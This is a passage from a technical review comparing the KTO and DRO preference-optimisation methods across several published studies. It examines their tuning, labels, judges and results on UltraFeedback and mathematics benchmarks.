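The judge may also have rewarded length. The paper prints eight pairs of responses from the T5-XL models, and DRO-V's is longer in all eight, though sometimes by only a few words. One prompt asks whether a book review is good or bad. KTO's model answers "Good Review", while DRO-V's writes a paragraph about the reviewer's mixed feelings without giving either label. Richemond and colleagues say the judge often chose responses for being both helpful and concise, which is hard to reconcile with these examples. Eight pairs are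 too few to show whether length mattered, but language models used as judges often favour longer answers, and the paper doesn't adjust its win rates for length.

### Scores for DRO, labels for KTO

DRO trained on UltraFeedback's numerical scores, while KTO trained only on labels showing whether each score was above or below its batch's average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, these labels would capture about 64% of their variance. The labels didn't distinguish a slightly above-average response from an excellent one, a difference that DRO's squared error uses.

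Splitting each batch at its own average also makes the labels unstable. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 over the whole dataset, so the average of a batch of 32 has a standard deviation of about 0.18. If the scores were normally distributed, about 8% of the records would change label from one pass through the data to the next. These records have scores near the average, so DRO's reward term gives them little weight, but KTO treats them like any other thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

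Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a different way to use scores with KTO. The developer picks a threshold for desirable responses and gives more weight to records whose scores are far from it. Richemond and colleagues used a threshold without such weights and left λ_D and λ_U equal.

A company that has logged only thumbs ratings has no finer scores to give either method. Training DRO on the same labels as KTO would be the simplest way to make the test fair and more relevant to such a company. Richemond and colleagues don't report that experiment, so their result applies to graded scores and may overstate DRO's advantage on thumbs data.

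### How well each method was tuned

Richemond and colleagues tried three values of τ for DRO and the same three values of β for KTO, all on T5-Large. These are the win rates against the starting model:

| Value of τ or β | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The DRO paper presents the comparison as generous to KTO, because KTO's setting was tuned while DRO ran at a default of 1.0. But 1.0 was also the best value in the paper's search for DRO, so both methods effectively got the best of three values. The T5-XL runs then used 1.0 for DRO and 5.0 for KTO without a new search.

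KTO's best β is at the top of the range searched, so an even higher value might have worked better. It is also well above the values Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. They advise going above 0.1 when the starting model is already strong, but the highest β they recommend is 0.5, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The search did not test any values between 0.1 and 1.0, which is where the values they chose for instruction-tuned models lie.

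A β of 5 may have helped KTO by compensating for an unsuitable learning rate. Both methods used 1 × 10⁻⁴, but the paper reports a learning-rate search only for DRO, even though KTO's results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting. With β at 5, KTO's updates fade quickly, which would limit the damage from steps that are too large. The usually recommended rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ comes from work with a different optimiser and with decoder models, which have no separate network for reading the prompt, so it might not suit T5 either, and only a search could identify a rate that does.

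The researchers saved each model every 2,000 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate against the starting model. This gave KTO some protection, because they could have picked an early checkpoint if later training made the model worse. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing checkpoints. Picking the best of 20 noisy scores somewhat inflates the win rates against the starting model, but it does so for both methods and should affect the direct comparison between them less.

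Poor tuning alone seems unlikely to explain DRO's lead over KTO on T5-Large. Changing β moved KTO's win rate by 5.6 points, and changing the learning rate for both of DRO's networks moved DRO's by 5.2, but the lead is about twice as large as either effect. DRO's worst τ also did better against the starting model than KTO's best β. On T5-XL, DRO's lead in win rate against the starting model is only 3.3 points, so a single better setting might have removed it.

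Even if the lead is real, most of it may not come from a baseline that varies by prompt. After 10,000 steps, the version of DRO with a single value for the whole batch won 72.1% of comparisons against the starting model, 4.6 points more than KTO's best result in up to 40,000 steps. Something else in DRO, such as its squared error or its access to scores, must have contributed.

### A rerun with two judges

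Faye and colleagues repeated much of this setup to test RPO, which estimates the baseline from the logged responses without a value network. They trained Flan-T5 models with 77 million, 783 million and 2.85 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They used Mistral v3 and LLaMA v3 to compare RPO's responses with those of KTO, DRO and a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They did not compare KTO and DRO directly, so the only way to rank the two is by how often each lost to RPO, since the stronger method should lose less often.

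| Size | Judge | RPO over SFT | RPO over KTO | RPO over DRO | Loses less to RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mistral | 82.8% | 82.6% | 84.0% | KTO |
| Small | LLaMA | 63.7% | 65.8% | 65.3% | DRO |
| Large | Mistral | 84.2% | 86.5% | 84.9% | DRO |
| Large | LLaMA | 73.0% | 72.3% | 74.8% | KTO |
| XL | Mistral | 83.0% | 93.6% | 83.2% | DRO |
| XL | LLaMA | 68.4% | 61.2% | 67.2% | KTO |

The two judges, Mistral and LLaMA, rank KTO and DRO in opposite orders at every model size. Most of the differences are within the reported spreads. For KTO on the XL model, the spread is 5.9 points with Mistral as judge and 9.3 with LLaMA.

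More worryingly, RPO beats KTO and DRO about as often as it beats the SFT model. If that model is the starting model, as in the study by Richemond and colleagues, neither KTO nor DRO improved on it much, which conflicts with DRO's earlier win rate of 78.9% over SFT. Given that figure and RPO's 84.2% win rate over SFT on the Large model, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that RPO would beat DRO about 59% of the time, but the Mistral judge preferred RPO 84.9% of the time. Different judges and prompts could explain part of the gap, but KTO and DRO may also have been trained badly in the reruns.

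Faye and colleagues set τ (β for KTO) to 1.0 in all methods, intending to reduce its influence on the comparison. In the earlier search, 1.0 was DRO's best value and KTO's worst, so the choice probably favoured DRO. The learning rate was again 1 × 10⁻⁴ for every method. They don't report what threshold, if any, they used to turn UltraFeedback's scores into labels for KTO.

For their test prompts, Faye and colleagues selected 1,000 examples whose response had a score of 10, which they took as a sign of high quality. This selection leaves out prompts on which no model had done well. A shared reference point and a separate baseline should differ most on such hard prompts, so the test is less informative about the two methods without them.

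The study also measured how closely the models' responses resembled reference responses. DRO scored higher than KTO at all three sizes on BERTScore, which compares meaning, and on ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences. KTO scored higher on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, at the two smaller sizes. KTO's BLEU score fell from 0.044 on the Large model to 0.011 on the XL model, and its BERTScore also fell. These drops look more like the result of a failed training run than a weakness of shared reference points. The scores are weak evidence for either method because many good answers to an open-ended prompt share few words with the reference.

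### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

The most useful later comparison is in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces DQO and tests it against KTO and DRO baselines on three decoder models of about 7 billion parameters. DQO treats each token as a separate decision and learns a value for every partial response. If the whole response counts as one decision, the basic DQO loss becomes DRO's.

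Each model wrote 20 solutions to every training problem, and a checker marked each solution right or wrong. KTO and DRO used the same solutions and labels, which removes the largest unfairness in the earlier test. The models were Gemma 1.1, Qwen2 and a version of Qwen2.5-Math that the researchers had first fine-tuned on 4,096 long worked solutions. Gemma and Qwen2 trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition questions, while Qwen2.5-Math trained on olympiad-level problems.

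The shares of correct solutions in this table come from dividing the size of the paper's second training set, which contains only correct solutions, by the full number of solutions. The paper doesn't list these shares directly. The other columns show accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token.

| Model | Test | Correct solutions in training data | Before | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
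| Gemma 1.1 | GSM8K | 31% | 39.65 | 50.49 | 62.92 |
| Gemma 1.1 | MATH | 19% | 17.04 | 18.56 | 24.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 25% | 76.57 | 78.62 | 79.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH | 25% | 58.56 | 61.26 | 66.92 |
| Qwen2 | GSM8K | 63% | 76.19 | 86.35 | 86.73 |
| Qwen2 | MATH | 63% | 53.74 | 58.84 | 58.50 |

DRO beat KTO by 12.4 points on GSM8K with Gemma, which is about 164 of the test's 1,319 problems and far more than chance would produce. With Qwen2, the two methods were nearly equal. When the models sampled their answers instead, KTO led on Qwen2 by about one point on both tests, while DRO kept its lead on the other two models. Results followed the same pattern on AIME 2024, a competition with much harder problems, where DRO led on Qwen2.5-Math (17.0% to 15.6%) and KTO led on Qwen2 (9.2% to 8.4%).

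DRO's lead is therefore largest where most training solutions were wrong, and it disappears where most were right. One would expect this pattern if KTO ran without class weights. Ji and colleagues list no λ weights, so they probably kept the default of 1. For Gemma, the rule from Ethayarajh and colleagues would set λ_D between 4.3 and 6.5 on MATH and between 2.2 and 3.4 on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-Math, it would set λ_D between 3.0 and 4.5. Without these weights, KTO mostly trained the model to make wrong solutions less likely. DRO's value network can correct for the imbalance without class weights, and 20 solutions per problem gave it plenty of data to learn a separate baseline for each problem.

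The tuning was also unequal. Ji and colleagues reused DPO's settings for KTO and cite the KTO paper as recommending this. The revised KTO paper warns that the best settings for DPO don't necessarily transfer, and that KTO usually needs two to ten times DPO's learning rate. It suggests starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Ji and colleagues trained KTO with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for Gemma and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the Qwen models, which are 100 and 50 times lower.

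The search for DRO covered five values of τ, three learning rates for the policy and two for the value network. DRO was trained for up to five passes and KTO for one, but the best DRO checkpoint, which was the one kept, came after the first pass. The chosen learning rate for DRO was twice KTO's on Gemma and five times KTO's on the Qwen models, though DRO also used batches four times as large and so took fewer steps per pass.

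KTO's results on Gemma look like undertraining. Its score on GSM8K rose by 10.8 points, while DPO's rose by 23.8 at the same learning rate. But the learning rate can't easily explain the difference between the two Qwen models. KTO used 1 × 10⁻⁷ on both, yet it matched DRO on Qwen2 and fell behind it on Qwen2.5-Math. The share of correct solutions is a more plausible explanation, although the two models also differ in their starting ability and the length of their solutions. Rerunning KTO on Qwen2.5-Math with λ_D at about 3 or 4 would test this explanation with little compute.

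DRO's settings didn't carry over from T5 either. The best τ was 0.03, compared with 1.0 in the earlier test. If right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, lowering τ from 1.0 to 0.03 raises the gap between the target log ratios for a right and a wrong answer to the same problem from 1 to 33. The larger gap makes sense in mathematics, where a wrong answer has little value and there is good reason to move the policy far from the reference, but developers can't rely on DRO's default any more than on KTO's.

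Neither KTO nor DRO was clearly the best choice. On Qwen2.5-Math, fine-tuning on the correct solutions scored 71.40 on MATH and 23.1% on AIME, well ahead of KTO and DRO. Fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times DRO's, so KTO and DRO might have done better with a higher learning rate. On Gemma, fine-tuning on the correct solutions beat KTO but scored well below DRO.

On eight A100 processors, the study's KTO runs took about four hours for Gemma and Qwen2 and eight for Qwen2.5-Math, while its DRO runs took about six and ten. The value network thus added roughly two hours in each case, but the runs also differed in batch size and number of passes, so the comparison is inexact.

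### Comparisons with a close relative of DRO

A*-PO estimates V*(x) from sampled responses before training, so it needs no value network. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared an offline version of A*-PO with KTO on three decoder models. They trained the models on eight solutions to each MATH problem, each marked right or wrong, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

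| Model | Before | KTO | A*-PO | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.75 | 46.23 | 44.82 | 46.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43.56 | 46.36 | 46.01 | 47.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.63 | 29.32 | 29.64 | 29.67 |

KTO did slightly better than A*-PO on both Qwen models, and no method in the table changed Llama much. The last column shows a simpler method that raises the length-adjusted probability of correct solutions and lowers that of wrong ones, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline subtracted. It did at least as well as the other two on every model. Estimating V*(x) for each problem therefore had no visible benefit here, even though MATH problems vary widely in difficulty. The losses also differ in other ways, so a disadvantage elsewhere could have hidden a benefit from the baseline.

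Oh and colleagues gained much more by changing how strongly the simple method updates on each solution. Right and wrong solutions to the same problem share many steps, so lowering the probability of a wrong one also makes useful steps less likely. Their method predicts how training will change the policy and weakens the update on a wrong solution before its probability has fallen. This raised the average for Qwen3 from 46.26 to 51.77. Applying the change only to wrong solutions gave 47.89, whereas applying it only to right ones made the model collapse. In this setting, controlling the updates from wrong answers mattered more than the choice between KTO's reference point and a computed baseline.

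### Why direct comparisons are rare

Many studies of single ratings include KTO, but few include DRO. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) tested KTO, BCO and its own method, DDRO, on unpaired UltraFeedback data with Pythia and LLaMA models, and used DPO for a separate comparison on pairs. DDRO has no value network and is not a version of DRO, despite the similar name. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* uses a value network and reports gains over DPO on mathematics and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. However, it doesn't separate the effect of a learned baseline from that of token-level values.

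One reason for the shortage is that DRO has lacked an open implementation. A researcher who wants to include it has to write and tune it from the published description, which makes a poor result hard to interpret. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their 2025 experiments partly for this reason and partly because they wanted to compare methods that train only a policy. They left out KTO because it had done worse than DPO in earlier tests on similar benchmarks.

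The study by Ji and colleagues is the main evidence on how KTO and DRO compare on decoder models. No study published by late 2026 appears to compare them on ratings from real users. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, and the mathematics labels come from automatic checkers, so neither shows what happens when users choose which responses to rate. The direct comparisons also used data with several responses to many or all of the prompts, unlike a production log.

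The following table sets out the comparisons, including the one that used A*-PO in place of DRO.

| Study | Data | Labels each method saw | Models | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richemond and colleagues | UltraFeedback | DRO: scores. KTO: above or below the batch average | T5, 770M and 3B | Three values each of τ and β; learning-rate search reported only for DRO | DRO beat KTO 63.4% to 36.6% and 57.5% to 42.5% |
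| Faye and colleagues | UltraFeedback; test examples with a score of 10 | DRO: scores. KTO: threshold not given | Flan-T5, 77M to 2.85B | τ and β fixed at 1.0 | No direct comparison; the two judges disagree at every size |
| Ji and colleagues | Mathematics, 20 solutions per problem | Both: right or wrong | Gemma 1.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5-Math, about 7B | DRO: its own search. KTO: DPO's settings, apparently without class weights | DRO ahead on two models, about equal on Qwen2 |
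| Oh and colleagues | Mathematics, eight solutions per problem | KTO and A*-PO: right or wrong | Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | Searches for every baseline method | KTO slightly ahead of A*-PO on two models, about equal on Llama |
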